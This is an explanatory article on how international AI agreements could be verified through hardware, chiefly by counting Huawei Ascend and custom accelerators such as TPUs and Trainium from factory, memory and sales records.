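# Hardware Verification of AI Agreements for Chinese, Custom and Novel Chips

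## What hardware verification checks and what hardware it assumes

Hardware verification of AI agreements means examining the computers on which a state builds and runs AI systems to check whether it keeps its promises about artificial intelligence. The idea borrows from arms control, where inspectors count missiles and measure stocks of nuclear material. Most of the detailed proposals date from 2023 or later, and most focus on data centres full of processors that the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

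Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model above a certain size. (Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, its weights, using vast amounts of data.) While both buy their processors from foreign suppliers, each can learn something about the other from people outside the other's control. The designer knows what the processor can do, the factory knows how many it made, and the shipper knows where they went. If one state then starts training on processors that its own engineers design and its own factories produce, everyone who knows those things answers to the government the other state wants to check.

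Something close to this has begun to happen. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chinese state carrier published a model with 285 billion weights after training it on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, with Huawei's own software and no Nvidia hardware. *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives the same count and adds that the researchers reshaped the model to suit the chips. Both outlets are small, and outsiders would find it hard to check that no Nvidia chips were used.

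The run is still unusual. China's leading laboratories, including DeepSeek, train largely on Nvidia chips and use more domestic chips to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (September 2026). In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Huawei hardware had handled the refining stage of a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers in general still struggled with training. Huawei said at its annual conference that many Chinese developers would begin training on its newer Ascend 950DT in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

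### Why chips, and how companies make them

An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a drive, but computing power is bulky. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for checking computing power: advanced AI requires it, large amounts are visible, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and a few companies control it. Electricity is bulky too, but it has so many other uses that inspectors could not trace it all without prying into unrelated business.

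These processors are accelerators, also called AI chips. They specialize in multiplying large grids of numbers, with very many calculations in parallel, which is nearly all the work of training or running a model. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are accelerators.

Making an AI accelerator takes several steps, often at different companies. A designer describes the circuit in a specialised programming language, and software turns that description into a physical layout. A factory, or foundry, prints the layout onto a disc of silicon in as many as a hundred layers, then cuts the disc into pieces called dies. Memory makers stack thin memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the accelerator busy. A packaging plant mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side in one chip. Server builders put several chips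 in a box with ordinary processors and network cards, and a data centre operator wires thousands of boxes together.

Nearly every handover of Nvidia's chips in this chain is between companies, and often between countries, and each leaves orders and shipping papers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because they regard this supply chain as "narrow and amenable to monitoring".

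Huawei's supply chain is shorter and mostly domestic. The company designs the Ascend accelerators, the CPUs that work with them and the interconnect that joins them, and sells them together as finished systems of up to thousands of chips. It has also begun using its own memory, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes chips for it. Few of these products leave China, so a foreign inspector cannot simply buy one to take apart. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, ruling out a full international launch for lack of capacity, with limited volumes going to a few countries.

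### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives the fullest account of what a verification scheme has to achieve. It uses two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party that must show it complies, usually a government answering for the companies on its territory. The Verifier is the party that checks, either a rival state or an international body. In a treaty between two powers, each side is both Prover and Verifier.

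The Prover declares which large groups of accelerators it owns and what it used them for. The Verifier then asks whether the declarations are correct and whether they are complete, a pair of questions that Baker and colleagues took over from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They divide the pair into four subgoals, here applied to the limit on training:

1. Declared work is what it claims to be. If the Prover declares that a cluster spent March and April training a certain model on certain data, the cluster did exactly that.
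2. Declared work passes the tests. The training run stays under the agreed limit, or, under a different treaty, the model passes a safety evaluation.
3. The use of known data centres is fully accounted for. The declared jobs add up to roughly all the computation the chips there could have done, which leaves no room for a secret run alongside the declared ones.
4. No hidden data centres exist, and no hidden collection of scattered chips that could do the same job.

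If all four subgoals hold, the Prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. But a cheat needs to get past only one and will pick the easiest, so the chance of catching a violation is about the same as the chance of catching it at the worst-guarded subgoal. If a state makes accelerators that nobody outside can count, the fourth subgoal fails, and excellent monitoring inside the declared data centres does not make up for it. A careful cheat could also split a violation, with half at a hidden site and half in unrecorded hours at a known one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold at half the overall limit.

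Some treaties need less verification. A cap on how many chips a state may own requires only the fourth subgoal. Under a limit on training, the Verifier can ignore the details of other work if it can establish that the work was not training.

The framework covers activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues chose that scale because frontier development happens there and because lower thresholds would soon cover computers in private homes. By their count, 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100s, an accelerator of the same generation. Checks that rely on sampling also struggle to distinguish small violations from noise. The framework also covers chips spread across several buildings if one owner controls them. Scher and Thiergart worry about this case because sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together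 carry out a large training run, and they conclude that inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too.

"Thousands of high-end chips" also represents different amounts of computing power depending on the maker. Tom's Hardware lists peak 8-bit performance of 10 quadrillion operations a second for Nvidia's B300 and 1 quadrillion for the Ascend 950DT, so a threshold of 5,000 B300s would correspond to 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would match about 16,000 B300s on this measure. Either count is well within the framework's scope.

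### On the chip, around the chip, and through people

Baker and colleagues sort more than twenty possible mechanisms into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that, if it worked fully, could cover all four subgoals without the other layers. One layer is on the chip, two are around it, and three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work).

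The on-chip layer uses security functions that the manufacturer builds into the accelerator. The chip would start only with approved system software, which would keep signed records of which model ran on which data. Those records would support the first three subgoals. For the fourth, chips could be built to run at full speed only with a licence that is renewed periodically, so a hidden data centre would soon become useless.

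The off-chip layers put separate devices around ordinary accelerators. One layer uses network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between chips so that a Verifier can compare it with the declared work. The other uses analog sensors, chiefly power meters, to estimate how much computing took place. It also uses a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides have inspected, to rerun samples of the declared work and check that the results match. Neither taps nor meters can find an undeclared data centre, so both layers also need either a chain of custody, in which inspectors track chips from the factory to the scrapyard, or sealed servers that stop working if they are used in ways that break the rules.

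Built-in functions give the clearest view because they have direct access to the code and data. Their weakness is that the same silicon does the work and certifies it. Designers have strong commercial reasons to favour speed over security, and nobody can repair a flaw in the hardware once the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. External devices avoid many of these problems. Engineers can fit them to existing chips, and both sides can agree on a simple, open design and watch its manufacture. But the Verifier has to infer from outside what a chip did, with margins of error that could hide some undeclared work. Precise coverage might also take a device for every accelerator, which means millions of them.

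None of this is ready. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, using purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centres and one jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted about hardware-based checks between states gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

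### What the hardware layers take for granted

The designs above work best on hardware with certain properties, and Nvidia's chips, made by TSMC and sold worldwide, come closer to having them than most. Seven of these properties matter for other hardware.

| Assumption | What leans on it | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms design accelerators, so a Verifier can study each product closely. | Deciding which chips an agreement covers | Custom chips and the definition of an AI chip |
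| Few factories make accelerators, so counting at the factory gate catches nearly all of them. | Chain of custody; the search for hidden data centres | Counting chips made in China |
| The firm that designs the chip is independent of the party that operates it. | Signed records from the chip; its stated performance | Security features built into the chip |
| The chip has security features that its operator cannot defeat. | On-chip records and licences | Security features built into the chip |
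| A device outside the chip can intercept and read the traffic between chips. | Network taps | Monitoring the network between chips |
| The power a chip draws tracks the computation it does. | Accounting for all the work in known data centres | Estimating computation from power use |
| A second machine can reproduce the results of declared work. | Checks on a trusted cluster | Re-running declared work on trusted machines |

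Several of these assumptions may not hold for chips that compute with light or continuous electrical signals. The section on analog, photonic and other unconventional hardware covers these chips.

Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a chip's designer, manufacturer, data centre and user all collude under government direction. They suggest that a Verifier could take chips at random, strip them layer by layer under an electron microscope and compare them with the claimed design. It could also cancel the designer's authority to approve software updates, and measure performance itself instead of trusting the data sheet. These measures are slow and expensive, and they require the designer to hand over at least part of the design.

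China has faced this problem from the start, because Nvidia is an American company. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have the same reasons to distrust an Nvidia chip's signed records as an American inspector would have to distrust a Huawei chip's. TSMC belongs to neither side, though Beijing may disagree. As China moves to its own chips, American inspectors lose their one advantage, that the chips in Chinese data centres came from a firm they could question.

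Some verification mechanisms transfer to hardware other than Nvidia's more easily than others. Power metering, network taps and re-execution rely mostly on how digital chips behave, so they should carry over to an Ascend or a TPU with engineering work. Adapting them would take new measurements for each chip model, taps for a different interconnect, and software that gives repeatable results. Counting chips and trusting their signed records depend on who makes the chips. Better engineering in the data centre does little for either, because both need access to factories and designs, which only the government under inspection can grant.

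The division between the two groups is not exact. To repeat a sample of work that ran on Ascend chips, a Verifier would ideally use Ascend chips, but the maker might have planted something in them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware, or that the Verifier could emulate the Prover's chips in software. One of their interviewees put the overhead of emulation at around 10,000 times, which rules it out for all but very small samples.

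## Counting chips made in China

A Verifier has to know how many AI chips exist before it can look for hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a two-stage process in which inspectors first establish a starting inventory, by checking a state's declarations in its data centres or by monitoring chip factories. They then use cameras or functions on the chip to make sure no chip leaves its declared site. Mistakes in the starting inventory persist through the second stage, because inspectors don't monitor chips that are missing from it.

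### The paper trail of a TSMC-made chip

Nvidia's B300 has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Nvidia orders the wafers from TSMC, which records how many wafers it starts and how many good dies they yield. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory and invoice for it. The packaging plant records how many finished chips leave its line, and Nvidia gives each one a serial number. When the chips or servers cross a border, the exporter files a customs declaration listing their quantity, value and destination.

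A Verifier with access to all of these records can check them against each other. If the memory makers delivered 8 million stacks for B300s, Nvidia cannot have made more than a million B300s, even if its own records show otherwise. To fake the total, several companies in several countries would have to keep matching false accounts. The verified count could go into a chip registry, which Baker and colleagues suggest as one way to declare who owns which chips. Hard-to-forge identifiers on the chips would then help inspectors check the chain of custody.

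Outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips Nvidia makes from its published accounts. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates about 3.7 million chips for 2025. It bases this on Nvidia's projected data-centre chip revenue of $154.7 billion, average prices, and a reported split of 80 per cent Blackwell chips (the B300's generation) to 20 per cent older H100s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken of four to five million, according to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. IFP's estimate is therefore 7 to 26 per cent below Huang's figure, even though Nvidia is a listed company with audited accounts.

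### The Huawei, SMIC and CXMT chain

Nobody outside China holds the equivalent records for an Ascend chip. SMIC makes the logic dies of the Ascend 950PR on a 7-nanometre-class process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and XMC, a smaller firm, are starting to produce HBM in quantity. Chinese companies also package the chips, so a finished chip doesn't have to pass through foreign customs.

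Outsiders cannot be sure which factories to count. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe a growing network of companies through which Huawei is building its own chip factories. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei also set up SiCarrier, which copies foreign chipmaking tools. Tom's Hardware mentions two factories dedicated to Huawei and says their ownership is unclear.

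For a few years, outsiders could estimate how many AI chips China could make by counting the foreign parts it bought. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly to Chinese customers, 7 million of them in the month between Washington's announcement of export controls in December 2024 and the date they took full effect. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which need eight each. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, expects Huawei to use up its share of that stock in 2026. As stacks from the Chinese memory maker CXMT replace Korean ones, foreign companies will have sales records for fewer of the stacks used in Chinese chips.

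Huawei is the largest of several Chinese designers. Cambricon's accelerators are popular with ByteDance and compete with Huawei's for SMIC's manufacturing capacity. Baidu and Alibaba design accelerators and also run large clouds, so they can use their own chips with no sale to record. Hygon, better known for server CPUs, also makes accelerators. IFP cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that the other designers together make about half of Huawei's volume. Their share may grow. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028, with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba competing for the rest.

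### From wafers to chips

Without records, analysts work forward from the factory's capacity:

chips per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package

Yield is the share of dies that work. The numbers below are based on round assumptions for illustration and are not estimates of Huawei's output. Suppose SMIC makes 10,000 wafers a month for Huawei's Ascend chips. That is a sixth of the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to run on its most advanced processes in 2026, a figure they call conservative.

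A common approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter (300 millimetres) and A is the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI estimates that the 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and the 950 has two of about 400, which gives about 80 and 143 dies per wafer respectively.

| Illustration: 10,000 wafers a month for a year | 30% yield | 50% yield | Difference |
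|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (80 dies per wafer, two per chip) | 1.44 million chips | 2.40 million chips | 0.96 million |
| Ascend 950 (143 dies per wafer, two per chip) | 2.57 million chips | 4.29 million chips | 1.72 million |

For the 910C, changing only the assumed yield, which is unobserved, adds 960,000 chips a year, more than Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped in all of 2025. Real yields may be well below those in either column. IFP found published yield estimates for Ascend chips of between 5 and 20 per cent, a range that would by itself change output fourfold.

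Part of this uncertainty comes from die size. If defects are scattered evenly over a wafer, the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same line would. The same defect rate implies yields of about 18 per cent for the 910C's dies and 35 per cent for the 950's. A wafer would then give 14 good 910C dies or 50 good 950 dies, so an outsider who knew the number of wafers but mistook one chip for the other would misjudge the number of good dies by a factor of more than three.

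Huawei's roadmap will keep changing these inputs. The 950PR went into production early in 2026, and the 950DT is due at the end of the year. The 960 is due late in 2027, the 970 late in 2028, the 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations. Epoch AI expects SMIC's process to add only about 20 per cent more transistors per square millimetre over that time, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Putting four dies in a chip instead of two would halve the number of chips per wafer and double the performance of each chip. The number of good dies is therefore a steadier measure than the number of finished chips.

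The wafer figure is also uncertain. SMIC uses the same lines for phone processors, and nobody outside the company knows the split. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but they probably meant millions a year, because 20,000 wafers can yield at most 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size. Production time adds further error. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan's estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a packaged Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC, so wafers started in the summer become next year's chips.

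### Memory as a second ceiling

A logic die is useless without memory, so the number of HBM stacks also limits output, and the lower of the two limits applies. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. The illustration above gives enough logic dies for at least 1.4 million. While memory is that scarce, an error in the yield estimate hardly affects the number of finished chips, and surplus dies accumulate.

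Stockpiled dies matter to a verifier because any that are waiting for memory stacks can become chips within months of a delivery, whether CXMT makes the stacks or smugglers bring them in. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's output of Ascend dies would rise about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026.

Huawei has since found a way around part of the HBM limit. Patel and colleagues thought slower memory would not be good enough for leading language models, but Epoch AI concludes that the 950PR probably uses such memory, in a form close to the LPDDR found in phones and laptops. Huawei aims the chip at the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the prompt and memory speed matters less. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, half of them 950PRs, and HBM output does not limit how many of those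 Huawei can make.

The ceiling also depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's capacity as year-end levels and allows five months from wafer to finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

### Published estimates

IFP compares chips in B300-equivalents, based on a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. At IFP's rates, one B300 equals about 3.8 H100s or five 910Cs. By the same measure, it equals about 7.5 Ascend 950s, or 6.75 using Epoch AI's slightly lower speed for the B300. Comparing 8-bit speed alone gives ten Ascend 950s. The table uses IFP's rates and treats the chips in the first two rows as 910Cs.

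| Estimate | Ascend chips | B300-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for 2025 | 200,000 | 40,000 | Officials' statement |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, for 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | 60,000–80,000 | Company plans |
| Patel and colleagues, for 2025 | 805,000 | 146,000 | Factory capacity, stocks of foreign dies and memory |
| IFP, for 2026 | mixed | 62,000–160,000 | Two outside forecasts, converted |
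| Reported Huawei target, for 2026 | 750,000 (950PR only) | 100,000 | Company target |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | 1.5 million | about 230,000 | Memory supply, source by source |

McGuire repeats the figures in the first two rows without giving a method for either. Patel and colleagues think the official 200,000 is far too low, because Huawei had a large stock of TSMC dies and SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies on a few per cent of its capacity. McGuire calls 800,000 chips in 2025 an aggressive assumption and says it is double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. He also attributes to SemiAnalysis a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis's own page forecasts a similar number for 2026.

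The low end of IFP's range comes from SemiAnalysis's forecast that output would fall as memory ran out. The high end comes from a Huawei plan reported by Bloomberg. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* puts the plan at 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* adds that the projections include dies Huawei has in stock and rely on Huawei's own yield estimates. At IFP's rate of ten dies to a B300, 1.6 million dies equal exactly 160,000 B300s, so the top of the range appears to assume that every die goes into a working chip.

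Epoch AI's total consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs built with the remaining Korean memory and memory smuggled in 2025, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026. Its median matches the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. This match is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI took the 750,000 from a report of Huawei's own target. It took CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis, whose forecast is also the low end of IFP's range.

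IFP's range is 98,000 B300-equivalents wide, or about 490,000 of the 910C, enough for sixty clusters like the one China Telecom trained on. If the limit were 5,000 B300-equivalents, a Verifier would have to know a year's output to within about 5 per cent, but IFP's range extends 44 per cent either side of its midpoint. Epoch AI's newer median is 70,000 above the top of that range. Errors also add up from year to year, because a chip made in 2025 is still useful in 2028.

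These estimates are good enough for their original purpose, which was to judge whether Huawei can rival Nvidia. For that, it hardly matters whether Huawei makes 1 or 2 per cent of what American firms do. But a treaty limit is an absolute quantity, and a hidden cluster of a given size breaks it just as much in a country with few chips as in one with many. Baker and colleagues note that verification may be practical only for much larger activity, on the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips. With a limit that high, today's uncertainty about one year of Huawei's output would be about the size of one violation.

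### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies, in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company. TSMC's records would have shown the right number of wafers but the wrong customer, which misled outsiders. By IFP's conversion, the dies were enough for 290,000 B300-equivalents, more than any estimate in the table.

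A registry based on TSMC's order book would have assigned those dies to a company that did not have them. Physical examination exposes this kind of error. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. It added that China might not yet have made Ascend chips in volume, since the projections for Chinese factories came from models of capacity. The United States has since required foundries to check their customers more carefully. But Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets network switch chips and data-centre CPUs from TSMC through intermediaries.

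Smugglers can also divert chips after an honest sale. IFP uses an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Order records would include all of these chips but list buyers outside China.

### What outsiders can see without China's consent

Satellite images can show a new chip factory being built and give a rough idea of its size, but they don't show how many wafers it produces or whether those wafers carry phone processors or Ascend chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as supplementary mechanisms, useful for choosing sites to inspect but too easy to evade for anything more. A state that hides a building underground still risks exposure, because it needs contractors, who may talk.

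Purchase records cover more, because China still buys much of its chipmaking equipment abroad. The most useful are those for the deep-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the dies. IFP finds that Chinese firms have no share of the market for these machines even at home, and that ASML, the Dutch market leader, is still allowed to sell most Chinese buyers a model capable of 7-nanometre work. The sales records of ASML and its few competitors therefore list nearly all the machines in China that could make an Ascend die. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands do not control re-exports, so machines can also reach China through third countries.

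A list of machines gives only a loose upper limit on output. If SMIC put all of its 60,000 advanced wafers a month into Ascend 950s at a 35 per cent yield, it would make 18 million chips a year, about ten times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. Records of other equipment are patchy. The Dutch company Besi publishes its sales to China every quarter, and their share of its revenue rose from about 27 per cent to 45 per cent during 2025, which suggests Chinese firms are preparing to stack dies. The Austrian company EV Group, whose machines matter more for Huawei's stacking plans, is private and does not publish such figures.

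Revenue provides another rough check, which worked tolerably for Nvidia. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing that by Patel and colleagues' 805,000 chips gives about $9,300 each, less than half of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. The gap could mean that the older chips were cheap, that Huawei kept many for its own cloud instead of selling them, or that the 805,000 is too high, but outsiders cannot tell which. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled memory in a similar way, from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung parts, and calls the result highly speculative.

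### What inspectors could count with consent

Inside the factories, an inspector can look up every term of the wafer calculation. SMIC's production system records wafer starts, the masks fix the size and number of dies, and the packaging plants know how many dies go into each chip. Yield leaves the most room for cheating. In the illustration, 10,000 wafers a month carry 800,000 dies of the 910C's size. If half of them worked and SMIC reported 30 per cent, 160,000 good dies would go unreported each month, even with every wafer accounted for. Those dies are enough for 80,000 chips, or 16,000 B300-equivalents, about three times a 5,000-chip limit.

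Inspectors would need to test dies themselves and see the rejects destroyed. Testing a random sample of 10,000 dies would let them estimate a 30 per cent yield to within about half a percentage point, roughly two-thirds of the time. For a month's output of 800,000 dies, that is an error of about 1,800 chips, or fewer than 400 B300-equivalents. This would be precise enough for a limit in the thousands, provided that the sample is truly random and the testing equipment belongs to the inspectors. They would also have to count stored dies, because chips could otherwise be hidden in warehouses.

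Counting memory stacks would provide a separate check that relies on different companies. CXMT and XMC make nearly all of China's HBM, so inspectors at those two firms could put an upper limit on the number of chips from every Chinese designer that uses it. A 910C has eight stacks and a 950DT has four, so the number of stacks should match the number the finished chips require. The check would not work for the 950PR if that chip does use a relative of ordinary phone memory, which CXMT makes in far larger quantities for other customers.

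Visits to known factories cannot rule out an unknown one. To help find one, inspectors could, with consent, ask to see every lithography machine recorded as sold to China. Baker and colleagues also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Staff are another safeguard. A person who had worked in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's masks normally requires several approvals and that many people in the company would know about it.

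Beijing has a strong reason to refuse such inspections. IFP and Patel et al. estimate Chinese yields and memory output to argue for tighter export controls, and an inspector's report would give Washington the true figures. American officials could then see which component limits Huawei's production and restrict the tools for making it. An agreement might need to keep the figures within a joint inspectorate, or suspend some export controls in return. China could ask for the same access in the United States, where TSMC now makes some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona.

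Inspection would also start late. Adding Patel and colleagues' figures for 2024 and 2025 to Epoch AI's for 2026 gives about 2.8 million Ascends by the end of 2026. Inspectors who entered SMIC's factories in January 2027 would have to account for these chips from old production logs and Huawei's sales ledger, then find them in data centers across China. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might trace the locations and owners of many existing chips, though they expect it to be a challenge.

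## Custom chips and the definition of an AI chip

Chinese inspectors would find gaps in American sales records too, because some of the biggest operators in the United States design accelerators for their own use. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and attributes Google's lead to its TPUs. TSMC makes most of these custom chips and the usual HBM suppliers provide the memory, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, just as they could count Nvidia's. Outsiders without that access have few sales to count. Custom chips also vary more in design than GPUs do, which makes it harder to define which chips an agreement covers.

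### Chips that nobody sells

Google designs the architecture of each TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns the architecture into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. TSMC's order book would therefore show Broadcom as the customer, and an inspector would need Broadcom's records to learn where the chips went.

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its database of chip sales, estimates the number from other companies' accounts. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year, and its executives have put custom accelerators at 65 to 70 per cent of such revenue, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Epoch AI subtracts about $987 million that Meta spent with Broadcom, a figure that is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. That leaves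 $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

The price of a TPU is also secret. Epoch AI adds up the likely cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then assumes that Broadcom keeps 50 to 65 per cent of the price as gross profit. For the TPUv7, which Google released in November 2025, this gives a median estimate of $12,000. One semiconductor research firm had estimated $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50 per cent more chips.

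Epoch AI estimates that Google spent around $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. At the median price, that would pay for a million TPUv7s, with the computing power of about 2.3 million Nvidia H100s. The chip designers that Epoch AI tracks sold accelerators equivalent to more than 10 million H100s that year, so TPUs would account for roughly a fifth of the total. The true share could be quite different, because Google was still buying mostly older models.

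Amazon, which designs its Trainium chips through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, has provided a rare test of this kind of estimate. In early January 2026 Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, mainly by studying two large data centres that Amazon was filling for the AI company Anthropic. A month later Amazon announced that just over 1.4 million had "landed". The difference of 1.1 million chips is equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, dozens of times the size of a hidden cluster that a Verifier would need to rule out. The confirmed chips are equivalent to about 930,000 H100s, or 5 per cent of everything the tracked designers have sold since 2022.

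Epoch AI thinks that the designers it leaves out together hold less than a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026, so this group's capacity could grow quickly.

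Cerebras, which has signed a large deal with OpenAI, makes each chip from a whole wafer. Inspectors could easily count its chips because each wafer yields at most one. But Cerebras puts the chip's main working memory on the wafer and uses no HBM, so a check based on deliveries of HBM stacks would miss its chips.

Companies are also starting to sell custom chips that they used to keep for their own data centres. Google and Broadcom have decided to sell TPUs directly to Anthropic and to cloud companies, with deliveries probably starting in 2026. There will be invoices for these TPUs but not for the ones Google keeps.

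### Choosing a measure

Even with perfect records, counting AI chips requires a definition of an AI chip. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, sold about 38,900 chips in 2024, based on the growth rate in its annual report. Epoch AI estimates that only about 25,000 were data-centre accelerators. The rest were small chips for devices, at around 470 yuan ($65) each. Counting all 38,900 as AI chips would overstate the total by more than half.

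The word "chip" is ambiguous too. Nvidia's chief executive said his company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Epoch AI concludes that he was counting dies, two to a package, and that Nvidia had shipped 3 million chips in the ordinary sense.

The US government avoids some of these problems by covering chips according to their performance. Its measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

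TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The count includes only dense operations, so it leaves out the higher speeds that makers advertise for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip.

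An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C range from 780 to 800 trillion, which gives a TPP of 12,480 to 12,800. According to Epoch AI, the TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, and applying that ratio to the H100's TPP gives about 36,400 for the TPUv7.

The export rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. This covers small, fast chips that a buyer could combine to match a big one. The H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of 19.4. The 910C's density is lower, at about 9.5 based on Epoch AI's estimate of two 665-square-millimetre dies, because its older manufacturing process fits less computing power into the same area. Google doesn't publish the TPUv7's die area. Tom's Hardware's *The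 custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* puts the limit for a conventional package at roughly 2,500 square millimetres of silicon. If the TPUv7 stays within that limit, its density is at least 14.6.

Since late 2023, the strictest US controls have covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. All three of these chips have a TPP well above 4,800.

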